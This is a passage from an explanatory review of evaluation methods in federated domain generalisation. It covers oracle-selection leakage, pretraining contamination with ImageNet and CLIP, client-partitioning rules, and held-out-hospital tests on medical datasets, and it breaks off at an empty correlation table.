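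Reserving one source domain for validation takes less computation than cross-validation because each setting needs only one training run. The main drawback is the loss of training data. When photographs are the test domain, reserving the paintings removes 2,048 of the 8,321 source images and one of only three source styles. In a hospital federation, one hospital would have to score models without contributing to their training.

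The choice also depends heavily on which domain the researchers reserve for validation. Paintings resemble photographs more than sketches do, so they probably predict accuracy on photographs well. Validating on sketches might favour a model that relies on outlines and ignores useful texture. A dataset with many domains reduces this risk. On iWildCam, Bai and colleagues use 243 camera locations for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing.

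They report that choosing the model on a separate validation domain gave a better model in most cases but made no difference on FEMNIST, where the domains barely differ. But they advise using in-domain validation when there are only two or three training domains. Their PACS experiment has two, yet their main results for it use a separate validation domain, the paintings. They tabulate only the results with a separate validation domain, so the size of its advantage is unclear.

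They also call this procedure "oracle" selection, although it never uses the test domain. In DomainBed, "oracle" means selection on the test domain itself, so readers can't tell from a paper's label alone which data its researchers used.

### How much does oracle selection leak?

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* measures leakage as the test accuracy when oracle selection chooses the hyperparameters minus the test accuracy when source validation chooses them. The researchers used DomainNet and NICO++, a photo collection whose six public domains differ in background or setting, such as grass, water or dim light. They divided each dataset's domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other, then swapped the groups.

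They then varied how many test domains had to share the same hyperparameters. With one domain, the oracle could choose the best setting for each domain separately. With three, it had to choose the setting with the best average across them. The table gives the leakage in percentage points.

| Test domains | One at a time | Two together | Three together | Reduction from one to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
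| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 35% |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 38% |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 42% |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 79% |

The reduction follows from a simple inequality. If $A_k(h)$ is the accuracy on test domain $k$ with setting $h$, then

$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_h A_k(h).$$

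Suppose one setting scores 60% on grass and 50% on water, while another scores 54% and 56%. Oracle selection averages 58% if the setting can differ between domains, but only 55% if both domains must use the same one.

These leaks are much smaller than the 5.5-point oracle gain on Terra Incognita, but a leak of 1.26 points could still change which method wins a close comparison. The figures only include gains from choosing hyperparameter settings, so a researcher who also picked the best round could gain more.

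The paper recommends testing each trained model on several held-out domains, partly because of the inequality and partly because a model in real use may have to handle many new domains, and nobody can retune it for each one. Test results can also leak into model selection in a less visible way, because researchers who follow DomainBed's rules can still use earlier test results to decide which range of hyperparameters to search.

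The recommendation is hard to follow on PACS, where holding out two domains leaves only two for training. The researchers hold out pairs of domains on DomainNet and NICO++, but keep standard leave-one-domain-out evaluation for datasets with four domains. Rotating the held-out domain also makes leakage easy. Sketches are a source domain in three of the four PACS runs, so any settings carried over from those runs to the fourth, where sketches are held out, were chosen using labelled sketches.

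### When everyone tests on the same domains

A researcher may follow every rule and still benefit from other people's test results. PACS has been public since 2017, and each published score contains some information about its domains. Someone who builds on an idea because it worked well on held-out sketches has, in a weak sense, tuned on them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* concludes that benchmarking domain generalisation is strictly speaking "contradictory", since a domain is no longer unseen once someone has measured accuracy on it. Even looking at the held-out images before choosing hyperparameters counts as leakage.

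According to the textbook, repeated testing within a single paper is a much more serious problem. Its example is *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced RSC, a method that drops some of a network's features during training. The paper compares several ways of choosing those features by their average accuracy on the held-out PACS domains, which was 79.94% for the baseline and 82.91% for the best option. The researchers chose other parts of the method the same way, so those PACS scores are not an independent test of the finished method.

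Later results for RSC are mixed. In the DomainBed leaderboard that *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* reproduces, RSC scored 85.2% on PACS and ERM scored 85.5%. That comparison used a larger network, which may have left less room for improvement. With a network pretrained without labels, RSC scored 85.9% and ERM 84.1%, so tuning on the test domains may not explain all of RSC's original gain.

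The textbook's first remedy is to tune only on source domains and use the test domain sparingly, perhaps once per paper. This limits how much one research group can overfit to the test domain, but not the effect of many groups using the same test. If 100 equally good methods were each tested once, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score would on average be about 1.3 points too high. Journals and conferences may also be more likely to publish the methods that scored well by chance.

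Another remedy is to replace the test domains regularly. This would make scores from different years harder to compare, but the textbook points out that medical researchers deal with a similar problem. No two drug trials have exactly the same patients, so researchers use statistical tests to judge whether a difference in results could be due to chance. New benchmarks are expensive, however, because every domain needs labelled examples of the same classes.

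A benchmark's organisers could also keep the test data on a private server and publish only the ranking of methods, or add random noise to each score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest noise as an alternative to limiting the number of oracle queries. Either measure would make it harder to tune a method to the test data, but noise would also hide small real improvements.

Federated papers can inherit this problem by reusing hyperparameters from earlier work. *Hypernetwork-Driven Model Fusion for Federated Domain Generalization* reserves 10% of each client's data to measure in-distribution accuracy, but tunes hyperparameters for each dataset "according to reference papers". If those papers' settings were tuned on the held-out domains, they would carry over some information about those domains. *FedUDG* chooses or checks its own method's hyperparameters using only validation data from labelled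 source clients, but takes the method-specific settings for rival methods from the original papers or public code. Those settings may have been chosen by a different rule.

*FedUDG* also varies three of its method's hyperparameters after the main experiments and measures the effect on the held-out PACS domains. It states that these results were not used for selection. The default configuration had the highest mean of the seven tried. This could mean that source validation had worked well, but it would also happen one time in seven by chance if all seven were equally likely to come first. Either way, the choice of configuration had little effect on the comparison with rival methods, because the seven means differed by at most 0.91 points and even the lowest was about 1.5 points above the best rival.

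## Does pretraining make the held-out domain less unseen?

Even when researchers choose a model using only source data, the network may have learned about the held-out domain before federated training began. Most image classifiers start from pretrained weights, which are parameters learned from another, usually much larger, collection of images. The original PACS experiments had this problem when photographs were the held-out domain, because their network started from ImageNet weights.

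### Three FedAvg scores on PACS

The three published PACS scores for plain FedAvg compared here range from 53% (Huang and colleagues) to 95% (Bai and colleagues). In *FOOGD*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2024) report 72% as a baseline for their method, which aims both to generalise to new domains and to detect images of unknown classes.

| | Huang and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
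|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Initial weights | Probably random | Described as "from scratch" | Probably pretrained |
| Clients in training | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Held-out domain | Each in turn | Each in turn | Photo only |
| Reported score | 52.57 (mean) | 71.52 (mean) | About 95 |
| Score on photographs | 52.28 | 91.00 | About 95 |

Bai and colleagues tested only on photographs, so the 95% is not a mean over four domains. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results for pooled training, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 88.1% on held-out art, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches. The photo score is 12 points above the mean of the four, so the choice of held-out domain could explain about 12 of the 42 points between the lowest and highest FedAvg scores.

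But photographs aren't easy for every network. Huang and colleagues' FedAvg model scored slightly lower on them than its mean. On photographs alone, the gap between the two studies is still about 43 points.

The larger network probably explains only part of this. In *Boosting Federated Domain Generalization*, Raha, Adhikary and colleagues (2024) ran federated averaging on Office-Home with a range of pretrained networks. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised the mean by 11 points, from 59.6% to 70.8%. The gain from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 was smaller.

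Initial weights are the most likely main cause. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the clients held only cartoons and sketches, about 6,300 images at most, yet the model classified 95% of the photographs correctly. This is hard to explain unless the network had already been trained on photographs. Huang and colleagues' model reached only 76% on photographs, even when a client with PACS photographs took part. It probably started from random weights, or else training erased most of what the network had learned in pretraining. The two studies also used different optimisers, so a run that changed only the initial weights would be a better test.

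### An implausible score on paintings

Liao and colleagues' 72% mean is harder to interpret. Their FedAvg model scored 97.21% on art, 62.58% on cartoons, 91.00% on photographs and 35.28% on sketches. The art score is 51 points higher than Huang and colleagues' and 9 points higher than the score of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's larger, pretrained network. The 51-point difference accounts for almost 13 of the 19 points between the two federated means.

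Swapped column labels would not fully explain these scores. 97% is a normal score for a pretrained network on photographs, but the swap would make the art score 91.00%, still higher than the larger network's 88.1%. However the columns are labelled, two of the four domains have scores above 90%, whereas in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results only photographs do.

Liao and colleagues also leave the initial weights unclear. They write that they "pretrain all models from scratch", which could mean that they started from random weights or only that they trained every method themselves. With random weights, 91% on photographs would be almost as surprising as 97% on art. ImageNet weights would explain the photo score but not the art score, which could result from held-out paintings in the training data or from other errors. The 72% is therefore weak evidence of what a network can learn from PACS alone.

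### How photographs enter a test that withholds them

The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, which include dogs, elephants and guitars. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained to separate natural images from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. It labelled 89% of ImageNet as natural and only 1.2% as renditions, with the rest ambiguous.

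In supervised pretraining, a network learns to predict the labels of ImageNet's photographs. Researchers then replace its last layer with a new one for the seven PACS classes and send the network to the clients. When photographs are the held-out domain, most of the network therefore starts with features that already work on them. The final test partly measures how well training preserves those features.

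*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* compares two ways of training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on pooled source data. Linear probing trains only the last layer and keeps the pretrained features fixed, while fine-tuning trains the whole network. Fine-tuning should do better if the network can learn something useful about the held-out domain from the source domains.

| Held-out domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Difference |
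|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photo | 97.7 | 97.4 | +0.3 |
| PACS: art | 71.8 | 86.1 | −14.3 |
| PACS: cartoon | 53.8 | 80.4 | −26.6 |
| PACS: sketch | 45.9 | 77.1 | −31.2 |
| Office-Home: Real-World | 79.7 | 75.7 | +4.0 |
| Office-Home: Product | 77.7 | 73.9 | +3.8 |
| Office-Home: Art | 64.0 | 61.1 | +2.9 |
| Office-Home: Clipart | 50.3 | 51.1 | −0.8 |

When PACS photographs were held out, training the other layers on paintings, cartoons and sketches added nothing over the unchanged ImageNet features. Training them on the source domains added 31 points when sketches were held out. The PACS mean therefore combines one domain where nearly all the useful features came from ImageNet with three where the source domains contributed a great deal.

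The researchers also measured how far each domain is from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's features on two sets of images. The distances were 57 to 92 for the Office-Home domains and, in PACS, 128 for art, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches. Linear probing mostly did better, relative to fine-tuning, on domains closer to ImageNet. In a further experiment on four held-out domains, including Office-Home's Art and Real-World, accuracy rose as the researchers froze more of the network.

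*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* calls this leakage of test data. The term fits PACS photographs well, but better accuracy from linear probing than from fine-tuning doesn't prove that pretraining included the held-out domain. The paper cites a theoretical result that fine-tuning can distort good features, which would lower accuracy on a new domain even if pretraining had not included it. The experiment does show that a high score can depend little on the source domains.

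### Pretraining without labels

To compare methods, the paper recommends starting from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. Random weights are the safest choice, but most of the usual datasets are too small to train a large network well. Of the datasets the paper considers, only DomainNet and NICO++ are big enough.

With self-supervised weights, linear probing no longer beat fine-tuning. On Office-Home, a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, scored 43.4% with linear probing and 57.3% with fine-tuning. The paper takes this as a sign of less leakage. Another possible reason is that these features need more adjustment before a single layer can separate 65 classes, whatever images the features were learned from.

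MoCo-v2 trains on ImageNet's photographs without its labels, so a researcher can't rely on removing the labels to keep photographs unseen. Replacing supervised weights with MoCo-v2 weights lowered ERM's mean by 9.2 points on Office-Home but by only 1.4 points on PACS. Most of the benefit of pretraining on PACS may therefore come from the images rather than their labels.

The choice of weights may also affect which method ranks highest. The researchers ranked ten methods by accuracy and found that the rank correlation with random weights was 0.26 for supervised weights and 0.58 for MoCo-v2. Ten methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The leaderboards also differ in their hyperparameter searches and, on two datasets, in how many domains they hold out together, so the weights may not be the only reason the rankings change.

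### The same image or the same style

Web-scale pretraining makes it harder to keep any visual style unseen. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on a huge set of captioned images from the web. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest match. It can therefore be tested on PACS or Office-Home without any training on those datasets.

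Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguish two ways pretraining data can compromise such a test. Suppose a held-out PACS sketch shows a giraffe. Sample contamination occurs if the pretraining data contain that sketch or a near copy, and domain contamination occurs if they contain other sketches, whether of giraffes or anything else. Deleting duplicates removes only the sample contamination.

In an earlier study, some of the same researchers deleted training images that closely resembled those in several test sets, and CLIP still generalised well. This seemed to show that its success didn't depend on contamination, but they later found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million remaining images were renditions.

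### CLIP without the drawings

For the newer study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether fine texture was visible, and used most of them to train classifiers. They set the threshold so that about 98% of the validation images a classifier accepted were of the right kind. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

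They then trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of the same size but different mixtures. The table gives average accuracy on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets drawn from ImageNet's variants and DomainNet. The cleaned versions leave out test images of the wrong kind, such as photographs in a set of drawings.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural | Renditions | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
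|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, or by more than half on the cleaned tests, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, which could have raised accuracy. The middle row is a better control because it differs from the first only in the 13 million replacements, which were enough to restore the lost accuracy.

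The model trained on natural images still did much better than chance, which is low because several of these test sets have hundreds of classes. Some of what it learned from photographs evidently carried over to drawings. However, the filter was imperfect, so a few of the training images may have been renditions, and the true accuracy on an unseen style could be lower.

The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't noticeably reduce it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, though they had too few clean images to test this.

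### CLIP on 33 other datasets

Retraining a large model for every held-out domain takes a lot of compute. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried two approaches that need less. They first fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored for how unfamiliar it was compared with ImageNet. The fine-tuned model tended to do worse on more unfamiliar datasets, with a correlation of −0.756.

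This result has limited relevance to leave-one-domain-out evaluation. The unfamiliarity score averages one measure based on the images and another based on the class names. The image measure alone had a correlation of −0.099, compared with −0.608 for the class-name measure. PACS keeps the same seven classes in every domain, so a correlation that depends heavily on new classes is weak evidence about new styles.

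Their other approach was to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained it until its features for DomainNet images resembled its features for random noise, while also training it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general ability. The average over the 33 datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Training on the captioned images alone lowered it to 49.7%, so the forgetting step accounts for about 4 points of the 5.6-point drop.

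Forgetting also damaged abilities that the researchers wanted to keep. Accuracy on ImageNet was 48.8%, compared with 52.0% after training on the captioned images alone. Some of the loss on the 33 datasets may therefore reflect a generally weaker model rather than the removal of familiar styles. Retraining on filtered data provides more convincing evidence because it left accuracy on natural images intact.

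### Federated training on top of large models

Federated studies increasingly start from models like CLIP. In federated prompt learning, clients freeze CLIP's parameters and train only a short prompt, a set of numerical vectors that the model takes as input along with each class name. The server averages these prompts instead of whole networks.

*Global Prompt Refinement with Non-Interfering Attention Masking for One-Shot Federated Learning* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports leave-one-domain-out tests of this approach with three clients per source domain and one round of communication. It also reports results for CLIP with no federated training, which show how much the clients added.

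| | Office-Home mean | DomainNet mean |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 74.08 | 81.85 |
| PromptFL, a basic federated prompt method | 75.17 | 84.24 |
| Best method in the study | 81.24 | 85.79 |

On Office-Home, PromptFL reached 75.17% accuracy, but training on the source domains accounted for only about 1 point of that. The best method, one version of the researchers' own, added 7 points. That gain is substantial, since it removed more than a quarter of CLIP's errors, but it is much smaller than a reader would infer from accuracy alone.

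On DomainNet, over half of the best method's 3.9-point gain came from Quickdraw, a domain of very rough drawings, where accuracy rose from 43% to 56%. On real photographs, CLIP already scored 98.6%, so no method could add much. Qi and colleagues also found that CLIP without further training made most of the errors that their method still made. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so nobody can check how many clip-art images or sketches it contains, but a large web collection would almost certainly include both.

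Ordinary federated averaging also benefits from better pretraining. In the Office-Home experiments by Raha and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B, a modern network, scored 78.4% when pretrained on the usual ImageNet and 84.5% when pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger version with over 22,000 classes. Accuracy rose by 11 points on held-out Clipart and by 4 points on held-out Real-World photographs.

The share of errors removed was similar in all four domains, between 25% and 30%, which looks more like a general improvement in the network than a result of the larger collection containing more clip art. More data didn't always help. A ResNet pretrained on Google's 300-million-image JFT collection scored 68.7%, while a similar one with the usual ImageNet weights scored 74.3%.

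The mean rose by 25 points from ResNet-18 to the best ConvNeXt-B, without any special method for domain generalisation. The ConvNeXt-B result is 3 points above the best prompt method in the study by Qi and colleagues, although the two studies divide the data differently. Comparisons between federated methods are therefore fair only if every method uses the same network and initial weights.

### Should researchers avoid pretrained weights?

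People who build real systems have little reason to start from random weights, because pretrained weights are often free and usually raise accuracy, and labelled data may be scarce. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* accepts this argument and recommends the strongest available weights when the only goal is high accuracy on the test domain. For example, a company that wants to recognise products in customers' photographs doesn't care whether its model learned about photographs from ImageNet or from the federated clients' data.

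A good score on a held-out domain that pretraining covered isn't evidence that the model will do well on domains pretraining didn't cover. Hospital D's scanner may produce images unlike anything in ImageNet. If a model does well on held-out PACS photographs because ImageNet is full of photographs, that success gives D no reason to expect good results on its scans. Held-out sketches are a somewhat better guide, at least with ImageNet weights, because the network has to learn more from the source domains.

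The right starting point depends on what the researchers want to find out.

| Starting point | What the held-out score measures |
|---|---|
| Random weights | What the network learned from the source domains alone |
| The pretrained weights a real system would use | How well that system works on clients like the held-out one |
| The same weights, with and without federated training | How much the participating clients added |
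| Weights from data without the held-out style | Whether pretraining helps with a style it didn't include |

Comparing the model with and without federated training takes little work when the starting model can already classify images, as CLIP can. An ImageNet network first needs a new last layer for the benchmark's classes, so the nearest equivalent is linear probing. The clients could train and average only that layer, then repeat the run with the whole network. If the two scores were as close as they are on PACS photographs, training the rest of the network would have added almost nothing for the new client.

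## Does the result hold with many clients and with real-world data?

In the simplest PACS run, three clients train the model and each holds one complete domain. Few real federations divide data this way. A large hospital may run imaging centres with different scanners, so one client holds several domains, and two hospitals may own the same scanner, so two clients share a domain. Bai and colleagues criticise earlier studies for testing only federations with as many clients as domains, and use 100 clients in their main experiments.

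They describe each client's data as a mixture of the source domains:

$$p_c(x,y) = \sum_d w_{c,d}\, p_d(x,y),$$

where $w_{c,d}$ is the share of client $c$'s data that comes from domain $d$. With one domain per client, each client has a single weight of 1 and the rest are 0. If every client has the same weights, there is no domain skew between them. The held-out domain is missing from the mixture in both cases, so researchers can change how the source domains are mixed without changing the final test.

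### Dividing domains among clients

Bai and colleagues designed a rule to control the mixing for any number of clients and domains. The rule has to meet two constraints.

1. **Complete heterogeneity.** The rule must be able to separate the domains as far as possible. With more clients than domains, each client holds exactly one domain. Otherwise, no two clients share a domain.
2. **True partition.** Every client receives some data, every example goes to a client, and no example goes to two clients.

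Among the divisions that meet both constraints, they want the one with the most equal client sizes. If $n_c$ is the number of examples at client $c$, $\bar n$ the average over clients and $M$ the number of clients, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{c=1}^{M}(n_c - \bar n)^2.$$

Their reason is that a client with 99% of the data would make the federation almost the same as pooled training.

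The first step separates the domains completely. If there are no more clients than domains, the rule takes the domains from largest to smallest and gives each one to the client with the least data so far. This is a quick approximation, because the most even division is hard to compute. If there are more clients than domains, each domain starts with one client. Each further client joins the domain with the most data per client, and the clients in each domain split its data equally.

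The second step mixes the domains. Let $n_d$ be the size of domain $d$ and $\mathcal{D}_c$ the set of domains that client $c$ received in the first step. The number of examples from domain $d$ that go to client $c$ is

$$n_{d,c}(\lambda) = \lambda\,\frac{n_d}{M} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[d \in \mathcal{D}_c]}{\sum_{c'=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[d \in \mathcal{D}_{c'}]}\,n_d.$$

The first term divides the domain equally among all clients, while the second divides it only among the clients that received it in the first step. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 keeps the domains completely separate, and setting it to 1 gives every client the same mixture.

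Their example has two clients and five domains, with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 samples. The largest domain goes to one client. The other client has less data at every later step, so it receives the remaining four domains, and both clients end up with 100 samples. The columns below for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ give the formula's values before rounding to whole samples.

| Domain size | First client, λ = 0 | Second client, λ = 0 | First client, λ = 0.1 | Second client, λ = 0.1 | Either client, λ = 1 |
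|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 38 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 50 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** |

Two common ways of dividing data among clients fail on this example. The first sorts the samples by domain, cuts them into equal pieces and gives each client two pieces. With four pieces of 50, one client might receive 10, 20, 20, 0 and 50 samples from the five domains, and the other 0, 0, 10, 40 and 50, so they share two domains. The second draws each client's mixture of domains at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the mixtures are. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, each client takes nearly all its data from one domain, so two clients leave at least three of the five domains unused.

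On PACS, Bai and colleagues train on cartoons and sketches, holding out 20% of these images. With 100 clients and $\lambda = 0$, the rule would give about 63 clients only sketches and 37 only cartoons, with around 50 training images each. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a client with mostly sketches would also hold about two cartoons, so the two domains would still be almost completely separated.

### FedAvg with 100 clients

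The table shows FedAvg's scores on held-out domains, from 0 to 1. The scores are accuracies, except for iWildCam, the wildlife-camera dataset. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer. Py150 contains Python code, with each repository as a domain, and the task is to predict the next piece of code.

| Dataset | Source domains | Pooled data | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 |
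|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 2 styles | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Camelyon17 | 3 hospitals | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Py150 | 5,477 repositories | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| iWildCam | 243 cameras | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The change from pooled data to $\lambda = 1$ shows the effect of splitting the data among 100 clients with the same mixture of domains. The change from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 0$ shows the effect of separating the domains.

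For iWildCam, the score is macro F1. The F1 score for a species is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct and $R$ is the share of that species' pictures that the model identifies correctly. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

On iWildCam, dividing the data among clients lowered macro F1 by about 0.04, and separating the cameras lowered it by another 0.10, for a total loss of 43% of the pooled model's score. At $\lambda = 0$, each client holds two or three cameras on average, and its data probably include only the animals that live near them. If a rare species appears at just a few clients, the other clients' updates can easily override what those few have learned, and macro F1 is sensitive to this kind of loss.

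The changes on PACS were small and within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 2 points. This is weak evidence that federated training in general tolerates many clients, because the test uses only two source domains and always holds out photographs, which a pretrained network can already handle well.

On Camelyon17, FedAvg with 100 clients scored 5 points higher than ordinary training on pooled data. This gap is larger than the variation between runs, but it comes from a single held-out hospital. It might reflect the training settings as much as any benefit from averaging.

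It is hard to tell whether separating the cameras damages generalisation in particular or training as a whole. Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty on iWildCam to slow convergence, and they fixed the number of rounds and the total computation, so longer training might have recovered some of the loss. The ratio of federated to pooled performance on familiar cameras should help to distinguish the two, but the values they report for iWildCam (0.869, 0.714 and 0.571) exactly equal the scores on held-out cameras divided by the pooled score. They therefore probably contain no separate information about familiar cameras.

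Py150 is a better comparison. On familiar repositories, the federated model had at least 99.8% of the pooled model's accuracy at every level of mixing. On new repositories, its accuracy fell from 68% to 64% as the domains were separated. If both sets of figures are right, a federation's own tests could show no problem even when its model is worse for new clients.

### From one client to 200

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of clients from 1 to 200 on PACS, CelebA (photographs of faces) and Camelyon17. They write that accuracy on unseen domains "plunges from 90% to as low as 10%", which describes the worst-affected methods. On PACS, with 50 rounds and one pass over the local data per round, several special methods got much worse beyond ten clients, but FedAvg stayed roughly level.

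*FedUDG* found that increasing the number of clients had a moderate effect on PACS accuracy, with each style held out in turn. It kept the data the same but divided each source domain among one, two or four clients. For the four existing domain generalisation methods in the comparison, going from one client per domain to four lowered mean held-out accuracy by 1.6 to 3.0 points. Making the class proportions uneven as well brought the total loss to between 3.4 and 4.5 points.

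These results are consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that more clients can improve accuracy. Their extra clients brought new handwriting into training, whereas here researchers divided the same images among more clients. Training across ten hospitals with their own scanners might similarly add variety that splitting one hospital group's archive among ten departments does not.

### More communication did not always help

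Bai and colleagues found the peak at about ten communication rounds on PACS with more than one method. As the rounds became fewer and the local training between them longer, most methods' accuracy on the held-out domain rose and then fell. They suggest that rare communication may act as implicit regularisation, discouraging overfitting without an explicit penalty, but they leave the cause open.

The effect may also occur on domains seen during training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FL-MedSegBench*, ran a similar experiment on medical images from participating clients. On six tasks, they fixed training at 400 passes over the data and reduced the number of rounds from 400 to 50, so each client's passes per round rose from one to eight. On prostate scans and breast ultrasound, FedAvg did worse when clients communicated more often. On images of the eyelid's meibomian glands, nearly all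 methods did better with frequent communication.

A federation therefore can't assume that the most frequent schedule is the safest, even for its own members.

### Testing on a hospital outside the federation

Hospital data are a more realistic test than drawings because the differences between sites arise from ordinary clinical work. Liu and colleagues' *FedDG* introduced this kind of test to the field in 2021, for outlining structures in medical images. *FedDAG* follows the same leave-one-domain-out protocol but has the model predict a diagnosis or a class instead of an outline.

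It uses four datasets and starts every method from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The main measure is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. With two classes, AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows FedAvg's results with each site held out in turn.

| Dataset | Task | Sites | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | Mean AUC |
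|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | 5 | 87.9 | 94.2 | 90.8 |
| MIDOG2022 | Detect dividing cells | 5 | 62.1 | 81.8 | 76.5 |
| GDRBench | Grade diabetic eye disease | 6 | 55.9 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| ISIC2019 | Classify skin lesions | 6 | 70.5 | 95.6 | 83.3 |

On three of the four datasets, the easiest and hardest sites differ by about 20 points or more. At the hardest site in GDRBench, the model was only slightly better than guessing. A new hospital would want to know which of these sites it resembles, but it can't tell from the mean.

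In ISIC2019, three of the six sites are groups of images from the same hospital, taken with different equipment. When one of these was held out, the other two stayed in training, and FedAvg's AUC was between 90.7 and 95.6. For the three sites from other hospitals, it was between 70.5 and 73.7. *FedDAG* attributes the high scores to the shared hospital. Some sites may also have harder cases, but the pattern resembles the overlap between DSLR and Webcam in Office-Caltech. Holding out all three related sites together would be a stricter test of performance at a new hospital.

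The results label MIDOG2022's five domains as hospitals, but the dataset's description lists five types of tumour. Holding out one domain may therefore test the model on a new type of tumour as well as a new hospital.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. With Camelyon17's third hospital held out, FedAvg had an AUC of 89.0% but an accuracy of only 71.4%. The model ranked the tissue samples fairly well but often put them on the wrong side of the threshold between tumour and healthy tissue. A few labelled examples from the new hospital might be enough to correct the threshold, but in domain generalisation there are none.

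In *FedDAG*, FedAvg's mean accuracy across all five hospitals was 80.9%, well below the 95% in Bai and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset. Unlike that experiment, *FedDAG* used a random 10% of the images, four source hospitals instead of three, and a different optimiser. Accuracy at individual hospitals ranged from 71.4% to 91.4%, so the result of a study with one fixed test hospital could depend heavily on which hospital was chosen.

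*FedDAG* also retested Liu and colleagues' method, under the name ELCFS. The mean AUC of ELCFS was 4.0 points higher than FedAvg's on Camelyon17, within a point of it on MIDOG2022 and GDRBench, and 2.5 points lower on ISIC2019. Exchanging image styles evidently helps with only some differences between hospitals.

### Do strong results at participating hospitals carry over?

Zhu and colleagues grouped 27 medical datasets into nine tasks, with clients that correspond to institutions, scanners or published collections. For four of the tasks, they tested the trained models on five further datasets not used in training. These unseen datasets stay fixed rather than rotating, which is closer to giving a federation's trained model to a new hospital.

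The model has to outline an organ or lesion, and its score is the Dice coefficient in per cent. The table shows FedAvg's results, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Mean over participating clients | Lowest participating client | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal blood vessels | 73.01 | 68.50 | 63.37 (ARIA), 63.96 (IOSTAR) |
| Prostate | 84.05 | 76.35 | 82.20 (MSD) |
| Polyps in the bowel | 74.36 | 49.68 | 72.11 (Kvasir-SEG) |
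| Breast tumours | 80.62 | 71.90 | 74.43 (BUS) |

All the unseen scores are below the participating mean, by about 2 to 10 points. But on three of the four tasks, FedAvg scored higher on the unseen dataset than on its worst participating client. On the polyp task, that client's images came from a capsule that patients swallow, while the other datasets used ordinary endoscopes. A client whose images differ greatly from everyone else's can still get poor results after taking part in training.

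From these tests, Zhu and colleagues conclude that a method's success on unseen domains is "strongly tied" to its success across participating clients. If so, a federation could choose a method using results from its own clients and expect it to work well at new hospitals. Their main example is FedLWS, which adjusts how strongly each layer of the averaged model shrinks. Among the methods that produce one shared model, it had the best mean on the participating vessel and prostate clients and came first on the three unseen datasets for those tasks. On polyps, it had the lowest participating mean of the methods they tested on unseen data, and it scored only 20.69% on Kvasir-SEG.

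One method is weak evidence for a general rule. Their tables contain both kinds of score for seven methods, so we can compare the two rankings with a Spearman correlation.

| Unseen dataset | Rank correlation with the participating mean |
|---|---|
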